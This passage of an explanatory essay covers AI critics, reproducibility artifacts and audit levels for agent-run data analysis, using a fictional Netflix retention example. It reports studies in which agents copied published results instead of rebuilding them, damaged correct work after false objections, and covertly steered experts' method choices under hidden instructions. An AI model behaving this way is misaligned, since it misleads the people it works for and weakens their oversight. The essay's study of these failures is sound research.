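Atla chose tasks with verified answers, balanced between ones the agent reliably got right and ones it reliably got wrong, so the error rate was high enough for a good critic to help a lot. Atla doesn't report sample sizes or whether the human critics knew the answers. If they did, the comparison with the models was unfair. Atla also reports that critics prompted with a list of common error types did close to 10% better than its basic critics. This is modest support for playbooks like Netflix's, although the agent and critics in the test are now old.

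### Planted errors and false alarms

Newer models can find known kinds of methodological error far more reliably. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted the preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, which tested 15 models on three papers from an older experiment with human reviewers. According to Geekweek, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the planted errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers. Even the weakest model found more than half.

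The models' training data might have included writing about the old papers, so the team also used 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in these. According to Gomenyuk (2026) in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, both sets contained the same 14 types of error. Two other Anthropic models graded the reviews against a fixed answer key and were not told which model had written them.

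The human figure comes from Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of the three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors per paper (29% to 33%), slightly more than the preprint's overall figure. Short training courses made little difference.

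These figures may understate what the reviewers could have found. Nobody had asked them to list every error, so a reviewer who found one fatal flaw could recommend rejection and stop. Some of today's standards for clinical trials were also less widely used in 2008. But early stopping can't explain all of the gap, because the reviewers who didn't reject a paper had apparently missed its fatal flaws. They found fewer errors than those who did reject, and fewer than 40% of them noticed that the randomisation was biased.

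The models also flagged faults in 14% to 29% of the control cases, which had no planted errors, according to Geekweek. Some of these objections may have been correct, since published papers have real weaknesses. The models' most common complaint about unaltered papers was that the results didn't sufficiently support the conclusions. So the range is probably an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, but even a much lower rate would matter when errors are rare.

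Suppose a critic detects 96% of errors, has a false-alarm rate of 14% and reviews 1,000 analyses, of which 50 are wrong. It flags 48 of the wrong ones and 133 of the correct ones, so 73% of the flagged analyses are correct. If the principal needs 20 minutes to dismiss each false alarm, all 133 take about 44 hours, or nearly an hour for every error found. With a false-alarm rate of 29%, 85% of the flagged analyses would be correct.

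Published "false positive rates" can mean different things. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) reports that its critic caught 87% of genuine problems and had a false positive rate of 12%, which it explains as about one in eight flags being wrong. That is a share of the flags, while f in the net-gain model is a share of the correct analyses. The same critic would have a larger share of wrong flags if there were fewer errors to find, so a team can't use the 12% as f.

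AI reviewers looked much worse in another experiment. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 papers published in 2026 by journals including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 76% of the reviews, but individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%. When Hamroun planted one flaw in each paper, the models found only 17% to 60.5% of the flaws.

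A published paper may still have faults, so a recommendation to revise it isn't necessarily a false alarm. But a reviewer that recommends revision every time doesn't help an editor choose between papers. The low detection rates may partly reflect the type of flaw. Clinical trials follow strict conventions, and Rust's team planted 14 standard types of error, while the flaws in Hamroun's experiment were specific to each field. The two experiments also used different models, so the type of flaw may not be the main reason.

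For Type X, poor overlap and unbalanced groups resemble the standard mistakes, because the workflow already defines them. Misunderstanding how Netflix records the use of a new game is closer to a field-specific flaw. A critic's success at catching standard mistakes is weak evidence that it would catch field-specific ones.

### Conditions that favour a critic

A critic is more useful where the analyst makes frequent errors. Anthropic's agent reaches about 99% accuracy in certain business areas. If a critic there repaired 30% of the wrong answers, it would improve accuracy only if it spoiled fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 correct ones. The same critic could improve accuracy much more on a new type of question, or on data whose main terms have no agreed definition. An organisation can measure the analyst's error rate in each area on questions with known answers, and use automatic revision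 only where that rate is high enough for the critic to repair more answers than it spoils.

Stav and colleagues had two models score each part of a reasoning benchmark on how easy its answers were to verify. Self-review helped more on the parts scored as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). On the logic task, it removed an average of 66% of the errors, and no model lost more than 2.1 points by changing correct answers to wrong ones. The calculator in the American Express study also gave the analyst something definite to correct. A critic of data analysis can use outside evidence such as row counts, source definitions and diagnostics, but it has nothing comparable for an unrecorded confounder.

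A reviewer needs to be capable enough to judge the solutions it checks. In Tanveer's experiment, the weakest reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, could solve almost none of the problems itself. It rejected two of the 100 solutions and changed no final answer, but doubled the number of tokens. A reviewer also needs to avoid rejecting correct solutions. When Gemini reviewed its own work, it rejected 85% of the wrong solutions, more than any other reviewer, but also 35% of the correct ones. gpt-oss-20b, which is from another model family, rejected 56% of the wrong solutions and only 2% of the correct ones. It was the only reviewer to produce a statistically significant gain, although the difference between its final results and Gemini's could be due to chance.

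Gemini's false alarms did little harm because, as the solver, it kept its original answer after 15 of the 18. It changed its answer after the other three, and all three revised answers were wrong. If it had replaced all 18 correct answers with wrong ones, its accuracy would have fallen to 43%, below the 52% it achieved without review. A critic that seems harmless with a solver that rarely changes its answers may therefore do a lot of damage with one that changes them more readily. A team can check for this risk by counting the false alarms that the solver ignored as well as the answers it changed.

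*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents respond to a false claim that their finished work is wrong. The agents had no way to check the claim, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. Across 14 models, the highest rate of damage to correct work was 60% of runs. Stronger models often damaged correct work even after finding the saved evidence that supported it. If h were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the invented critic would need an error rate of about 17% to break even.

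For a critic to improve accuracy, the analyst must also act on its correct objections. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compared a separate reviewer with an open discussion among agents working on mathematics problems. The separate reviewer's warnings were more often right, but the final answers were less accurate because the warnings were less likely to change the solution. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each warning lowered accuracy further. Putting the reviewer's guidance directly into the solver's working context helped somewhat.

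Requiring a critic to use a set format doesn't guarantee better objections. In the image experiment in *LEDGE*, an untrained critic that had to give a structured diagnosis asked for edits to 22% of the correct images, three times the baseline rate. Training the critic on correct diagnoses lowered the rate to 6.5%. For data analysis, software could at least check that each objection cites a real line of the plan or a real diagnostic and quotes its value correctly. If an objection has no evidence that the analyst can check, the analyst should leave the analysis unchanged and pass the objection to the principal as an open question.

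## How a human reruns the artifacts and judges the result

After the actor and critic finish, the principal has to decide whether to use the result. Checking it properly requires rerunning at least part of the analysis, and the written report alone isn't enough to do that. For an analysis like the one on Type X, an organisation should save eight things.

| Artifact | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
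| Analysis plan | Nobody can tell whether the actor answered the principal's question |
| Specification | The auditor has to guess settings, such as how many days of use count as trying Type X |
| Executed notebook | There is no original output to compare with the new output |
| Data snapshot (a frozen copy of the records) | Late corrections to the records change the estimate |
| Software versions | A newer release of a library may have different defaults |
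| Random seeds (the numbers that start each random process) | The estimate moves slightly on every run |
| Run log | Abandoned versions disappear from view |
| Critic's report | Nobody can tell which objections the principal knew about |

The data snapshot is easy to overlook. Suppose the billing system doesn't record some late-May cancellations until June. A notebook run on 1 June counts those members as subscribers, but the same notebook run in August doesn't. The principal can't tell whether the code or the data caused any difference between the two estimates. Anthropic has the same problem when it tests its data agent, because the right answer to a question about live data changes when the data do. One of its remedies is to tie each test question to a snapshot date.

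Keeping a frozen copy of members' records may conflict with privacy rules, for example if a member asks the company to delete their data. The company could instead save the query, the row counts and a checksum (a short code computed from a file, which changes when the file does). Someone rerunning the analysis could then tell that the data have changed, but couldn't restore the original.

Cross-fitting splits the members into random groups, so the estimate can depend on the seed. An auditor should first rerun the analysis with the saved seed to confirm the reported number, then try a few other seeds. If the estimate stays between 4.9 and 5.1 points, the seed hardly matters, but if it ranges from 2 to 8, the original estimate was unreliable even though the saved seed reproduces it exactly.

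In oci-agent, the agents keep every version of their reports under version control, and principals can download the executed notebooks and rerun them. Chou and colleagues don't mention data snapshots, package versions or seeds, so a team that adopts the package should check whether its own set-up saves them. *When AI Analysts Disagree* describes a stricter set-up, in which the pilot agents ran inside a container, a sealed package of software with fixed versions, and could read the trading data but not change them. A structured log of each session recorded the model, the prompt, every tool call and the cost.

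The oci-agent notebook does its calculations with ordinary statistical code, so rerunning it with the same data, software versions and seeds should return the same estimate. The critic is a language model and may write a different report about the same notebook when rerun, so the organisation has to keep the original report along with the model's name and the prompt.

### Linking each sentence to its evidence

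A reader can use an executed notebook to trace a number in the report, but not necessarily a written conclusion. For a sentence like "Type X mainly helps regular viewers", the reader has to work out which cells support it, if any do. OpenAI's data agent makes this easier by linking its answers to the underlying query results. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having an agent build a map of its evidence while it works.

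The map is a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Some points are data, such as a source file or a variable in the code, and others are claims in ordinary language. The agent extends the graph in three ways:

- When code runs, the system automatically draws an arrow to each new variable from the variables used to compute it.
- With a command called "bind", the agent attaches a claim to an existing variable.
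- With a command called "infer", it derives a new claim from earlier ones and writes down its reasoning.

For Type X, the chain could start with the table of members and run through the trimmed table to a variable equal to 0.05. The agent would bind that variable to the claim "Type X raised retention by 5 points among members with propensities from 0.1 to 0.9." It might then infer that a promotion aimed at similar members would probably be worthwhile. A principal who doubts that conclusion can trace the chain backwards, and the answer counts as verifiable only if every claim in it leads back to the raw data.

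The "bind" command checks that the variable exists but not that the claim describes it correctly. The agent could attach the same 0.05 to "Type X raised retention by 5 points among all members", and the system would accept it. However, the arrows would still lead to the trimmed table, where an auditor could find the mistake.

Jin, Yang and colleagues trained a small model to work this way and measured how much of each answer a reader could check:

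grounding rate = claims supported by the evidence that the system exposes / all claims in the answer

The small model's grounding rate was 87.6%, so about one claim in eight still lacked support. Among agents that simply wrote and ran Python, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 78.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.6%. The small model also roughly matched Opus on overall task performance, scoring 73.7 to Opus's 73.2.

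A high grounding rate doesn't mean that an answer is right or even useful. One version of the model, trained without the stage that used complete worked examples, learned to attach claims to variables but not to solve the tasks. Its grounding rate rose to 95.0%, but its overall score fell to 37.8, and its score on one set of table questions fell from 73.6 to 6.2.

### Four levels of audit

A principal can rerun an analysis in ways that range from pressing a button to collecting new data. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the distinctions social science usually draws between them, and the table applies these to an agent's work.

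| Audit | What agreement shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same code on the same data | The reported number came from this code and these data | Whether the code or the comparison was sound |
| Change a setting | The result doesn't depend on that choice | Errors that every version shares, such as a missing confounder |
| Rebuild the analysis from its description | The description is complete and the original code follows it | Whether the described method was the right one |
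| Repeat the analysis on new data | The result isn't peculiar to one sample | Bias that recurs in the new data |

An exact rerun of a wrong analysis gives the same wrong result. Sonnet's unaided regression of retention on Type X, for example, would give the same inflated effect every time. The rerun is still worthwhile because it is quick and catches invented numbers, hand-edited tables and notebooks run out of order. But a principal who tells a manager that the analysis "has been reproduced" should say at which level it was reproduced.

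Published research has the same weakness. *REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a project in which 347 social scientists re-examined 110 papers in economics and political science. A quarter of the papers had coding errors, not counting trivial ones such as a wrong file path. In another paper, the code gave the same value to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other". The main findings changed significantly once reproducers fixed this error, but rerunning the original code without checking it would have reproduced the published table.

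Changing a setting can produce a different answer without revealing an error, so someone has to judge whether the alternative is as good as the original. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) had AI analysts reconstruct 579 published findings and then try other defensible choices. The system flagged 55 findings (9.5%) as possibly open to a consequential change. A medical expert examined ten of the most serious-looking cases. In seven, the alternative analysis only slightly qualified the original conclusion. In two, it did suggest a consequential change but was probably less defensible than the original analysis.

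Those ten cases came from the top of the system's ranking, so the other flagged findings are unlikely to be more serious. But in 41 of the 55 cases, only one of the AI analysts found the relevant alternative, so an auditor who changes one or two settings will probably miss most of the choices that matter.

### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

Kohler and colleagues tested rebuilding on 48 social science papers that people had already confirmed as reproducible. One language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper. An agent then received that description, the original data and the results tables with every number blanked out. It had to write new code and fill in the tables without seeing the paper, the original code or the results.

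The isolation was necessary because, in early versions of the experiment, agents that could see the published results often copied them. The team therefore scanned each agent's file and web access for forbidden sources, and checked whether any "result" was just a number typed into the code. A principal who wants Type X rebuilt should likewise hide the estimate. The inspector in AIRepr also works without the analyst's answer.

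For the three best agents, the rebuilt coefficients had the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. These are strong results, but three details put them in perspective:

- Guessing "positive" every time would have given the right sign for 68% of the coefficients.
- The percentages leave out coefficients that an agent failed to produce. The best agent got the sign right in 91% of those it produced, but it produced only 81%, so it recovered the right sign for about 74% of all the coefficients in the papers.
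- A wide interval is easy to hit. If the original effect was 5 points with an interval from 1 to 9, a rebuilt estimate of 1.5 counts as agreement, although a manager would treat the two numbers very differently.

When a rebuild disagrees with the original, the description may be at fault. Vague or incorrect descriptions in the papers were the largest source of discrepancies, ahead of the agents' own mistakes. One paper didn't specify which code identified Democrats in the data. One agent assumed 100 and got poor results, while another correctly assumed 200. Another paper didn't specify which type of F-statistic (a common test statistic) it reported. An agent that relied on its software's default got a noticeably different value, which is a good reason to save the software version.

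The agents' results also varied between runs. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on 20 of the papers. The overall grade for a table rarely changed by more than one letter, but about half of the individual coefficients were statistically different between runs. One failed rebuild of the Type X estimate would therefore be weak evidence against it. The principal should look for the line where the two programs diverge, since the cause is usually a coding fault or a gap in the specification.

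Defensible attempts to reproduce the same analysis can differ widely. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce a 2022 study of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The study put the stars' spread at about 2.70 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years). Every attempt confirmed that these stars cluster towards the centre, but the agents couldn't match the study's figure for the spread. The sample was also unclear, because the stated selection rule produced nearly 30,000 stars, while the study had used 18,000 to 20,000.

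The team then listed three choices that the published method left open: which stars to include (three options), whether to leave out the sky near the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct a known offset in the distance measurements. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of the analysis. All of them ran without trouble, and their values for the spread ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. One version matched the published value.

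The distance correction looks tiny. Astronomers infer a star's distance from its parallax, the small shift in its apparent position as the Earth moves round the Sun. In the simplest calculation,

distance in kiloparsecs = 1 / parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond

A measured parallax of 0.125 puts a star 8 kiloparsecs away. Adding the correction of 0.02 raises the parallax to 0.145 and reduces the distance to 6.9 kiloparsecs. The agents had read about this correction in the study, but they didn't realise that it affected the later calculation until they compared the 12 versions.

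Wang, Qi and colleagues fixed all 12 versions in advance and didn't use the published value to choose between them. Without that rule, the match would mean very little. Suppose that rebuilt values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 2.16 and 3.53, and that anything within 0.05 of 2.70 counts as a match. Each independent attempt then has a 7.3% chance of matching by luck, and the chance of at least one match in 12 attempts is

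1 − (1 − 0.073)^12 ≈ 60%

An auditor who keeps adjusting a rebuild until it matches the original can therefore "confirm" almost any result. The agents and reviewers in the same project examined 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that 11 papers left unspecified at least one choice that the reported numbers depended on.

### Whether agents can give the verdict

REPRO-Bench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, tests whether an agent can judge if an analysis holds up, which is a different task from rebuilding it. The agent gets a social science paper, its data and code, and a list of its main findings. It then rates the paper's reproducibility from 1 (the main findings can't be reproduced) to 4 (they can be fully reproduced). The 112 papers come with assessments by human experts, and an average package has 142 files.

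The best existing agent in 2025 gave the right rating for 21.4% of the papers, below the 25% expected from picking one of the four ratings at random. Hu and colleagues built an improved agent that reached 36.6%. But 48 of the 112 papers have a rating of 4, so always answering "4" would score 43%.

*PaperRepro* (2026) describes a newer system that assigns setup, running and scoring to separate agents. The highest score it lists among the earlier systems it compares against is still 36.6%. Those earlier systems used models that are now well behind the best, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current agent would perform. The scores do show that an accuracy figure needs a simple baseline beside it, which for a critic of data analysis would be a critic that approves everything.

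### A short audit of the retention example

The following audit would suit the Type X estimate. It mostly uses the first two levels, and the principal reads the critic's report near the end.

1. **Write down expectations.** From the plan alone, the principal notes which members the answer should describe, which confounders matter most and how large an effect would change the decision.
2. **Compare the specification with the plan.** Retention should refer to two months after the treatment window, and every trait in the adjustment should predate the window. If hours watched in April appear in the list, the audit has already found a fault.
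3. **Rerun the notebook.** With the saved data, versions and seed, the estimate should match the original. If it doesn't, the principal should find out why before going further.
4. **Count the members at each step.** Suppose a million members enter the analysis and 80,000 remain after trimming. The estimate then describes 8% of them.
5. **Read the diagnostics for the right sample.** Balance and the placebo test should refer to the 80,000 members behind the estimate. Netflix hasn't published a placebo result for the trimmed sample, so the principal would have to run the test.
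6. **Change settings chosen in advance.** These could include trimming limits of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1, and the original regression on the trimmed members only. The principal records every result.
7. **Record a provisional verdict, then open the critic's report and the run log.** Any change of mind should come with a reason that someone else can check.
8. **Match each sentence of the final report to a number.** "Members who tried Type X" and "members with propensities from 0.1 to 0.9" are different groups, even if the report uses one estimate for both.

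Suppose the rerun matches and the estimate stays near 5 points at every trimming limit, but the placebo test still fails. The principal should then refuse to certify that Type X caused the gain, because a stable estimate can be biased. The report could still include the finding that members who used Type X stayed more often than apparently similar members who didn't.

If a large budget depends on the answer, the principal could also have someone rebuild the analysis, and then repeat it on members from a later month. Suppose the first estimate is 5 points with a standard error of 0.5, and the later one is 2 points with the same standard error. The difference is 3 points, and if the two samples are independent its standard error is

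√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71

The gap is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The later triers may have been less devoted to the titles behind Type X and had less to gain from it. Even if the two estimates had matched, they wouldn't have proved the effect, because keen members may try new things first in every month. Randomising a promotion would be more useful than repeating the same comparison on new data.

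### Criticism needs artifacts too

A critic's objection can itself rest on a bad calculation. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, the system saved the alternatives and their results, so the expert could see that some alternatives were worse than the original choices. Nobody could have checked this if the system had reported only that 55 findings were fragile.

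An AI audit of papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman was published in November 2026 without its code or data. Readers can still assess an objection that points to a contradiction within the papers. But if an objection depends on a recalculation, they can't tell whether the economists or the AI made the mistake without redoing the work. Even then, getting a different answer from the audit's might only mean that they had chosen different settings.

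The same rule should apply inside a company. If the critic says that the Type X effect disappears when the analysis leaves out members who had used Type X before March, the critic should save the notebook that shows this. The principal can then run both notebooks on the same snapshot and see which members account for the difference.

### When the principal follows the agent

All of this assumes that the auditor forms an independent opinion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment suggesting that, contrary to the usual assumption, experts who delegate work to an agent often don't make the decisions that matter.

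In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference a task to complete in about an hour with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8. The specialists had to estimate how an advisory programme had affected farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending it. The task required four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. According to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), these included whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two comparison methods to use, and which farms to include.

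A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision, and the participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected if its preference had no effect.

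Some of them would have chosen that option anyway. Let c be the share of decisions that the agent's preference determined, and assume that nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it. In the remaining decisions, the coin flip matches the participant's own choice half the time, so

0.86 = c + (1 − c) / 2

which gives c = 0.72. The paper's main estimate is the same: an agent's support raised the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points. If a principal's decisions were independent and each had an 86% chance of matching the agent's preference, all four would match 55% of the time. By chance alone, this would happen 6% of the time.

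The agent had a large effect on participants who had already taken a side, though a smaller one than across all decisions. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that these participants switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. However, participants were not assigned to state an opinion early, and those who did may simply have been more confident.

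The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Mediafax reports that 54% of participants supported expanding the programme when the agent favoured this, against 36% when it favoured the other option, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Yet the agent's preferences on method alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense, because an agent can largely settle a recommendation without arguing for it, by influencing how the analyst measures success and which farms to include.

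Participants mostly remembered their decisions correctly, and 52% of those who answered a later questionnaire considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A principal's written explanation is therefore poor evidence that they reached the conclusion independently.

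The experiment covers only one task and one model, and the researchers made the agent's preferences strong so that they could measure the effect. An ordinary agent may push less. The researchers registered their analysis plan before most participants started, but 17 had already begun, according to the German site KIberblick. The researchers also can't tell from this design whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

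Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake in itself. The agent may even have prevented mistakes. Three of the 50 participants made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without an agent. But those 11 had less experience on average, so the agent may not be the reason for the difference.

Assessing every farm or only the enrolled ones is a choice between estimating the average treatment effect and the effect on the treated. A principal at Netflix faces the same choice in the Type X analysis. If the critic's report opens with "the trustworthy estimate is the effect in the overlap population, and it is 5 points", the principal will probably start to think of that population as the natural one. It may be the best population the data can support, but the manager may have asked about a different one.

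A principal who reads the critic's report first is also likely to check the problems it lists and feel that the review is complete. But a critic can flag poor overlap and a failed placebo test without addressing whether "using Type X" should mean one day or five. The experiment didn't test critics' reports, which a person reads once instead of discussing for an hour, so the effect could be weaker. Still, recording an opinion before reading the report takes a few minutes and gives the organisation something to compare with the final decision.

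Mediafax lists remedies that the researchers propose. The agent could present the case for both options, or ask for the specialist's opinion before it makes a recommendation. An organisation could also decide which choices must stay with people. In oci-agent, the principal already writes the plan, so the simplest step would be for the plan to name the estimand and define the treatment exactly. An agent can't influence a decision that the principal has already made and written down, unless the principal reopens it.

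### Source labels, sign-off and errors nobody notices

Few users of a company data agent have the time or training to audit its work. Anthropic says the people who ask its agent questions often can't check whether an answer is correct because they don't know the data. It therefore labels every response with the kind of source the answer came from, how fresh the data are, and who is responsible for them.

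The label ranks sources in three tiers. The most trusted is the semantic layer, a set of official definitions that gives the same number across the company. Next are tables described in reviewed reference documents, then raw tables. If the label shows that an answer came from a raw table of unknown freshness, the reader should verify it before passing it on. Anthropic says the label only helps the reader judge how far to trust an answer and doesn't make the answer more correct.

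A good label can give false reassurance about a causal claim because it describes only where the data came from. The Type X regression could have used official, up-to-date tables with a named owner and still overstated the effect, since the fault was in the comparison. A more useful label for causal work would add the population, the critic's grade and the level of audit a person has completed, such as "same code rerun, not rebuilt".

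Anthropic also requires a person to sign off on any analysis that goes to its leadership, which concentrates human effort where a wrong answer could do the most damage. The experiment with 50 analysts suggests that a signature means little if the signer has read only the agent's own account. A better sign-off would include a record of which artifacts the signer opened, which settings they changed and whether they recorded a verdict before reading the critic's.

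Neither measure solves the problem of silent errors, as Anthropic admits. Every day, it also compares the agent's answers on each area's most important figures with an official dashboard. That works for figures the company already tracks, but no dashboard shows the effect of Type X on retention. It monitors how often users reply with phrases such as "that's the wrong table", but a silent error produces no such reply. A low rate of complaints could therefore mean that the answers are good or that nobody has noticed the bad ones.

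An organisation can estimate its rate of silent errors by choosing finished analyses at random and auditing them thoroughly, including those that nobody doubted. If it audits n analyses and finds no errors, the highest error rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. Thirty clean audits would leave room for an error rate of up to about 10%, and it would take about 300 to bring that down to 1%. At Netflix's rate of more than 100 analyses a month, auditing five a month would produce 30 results in half a year. The estimate would cover only errors that the auditors can recognise.
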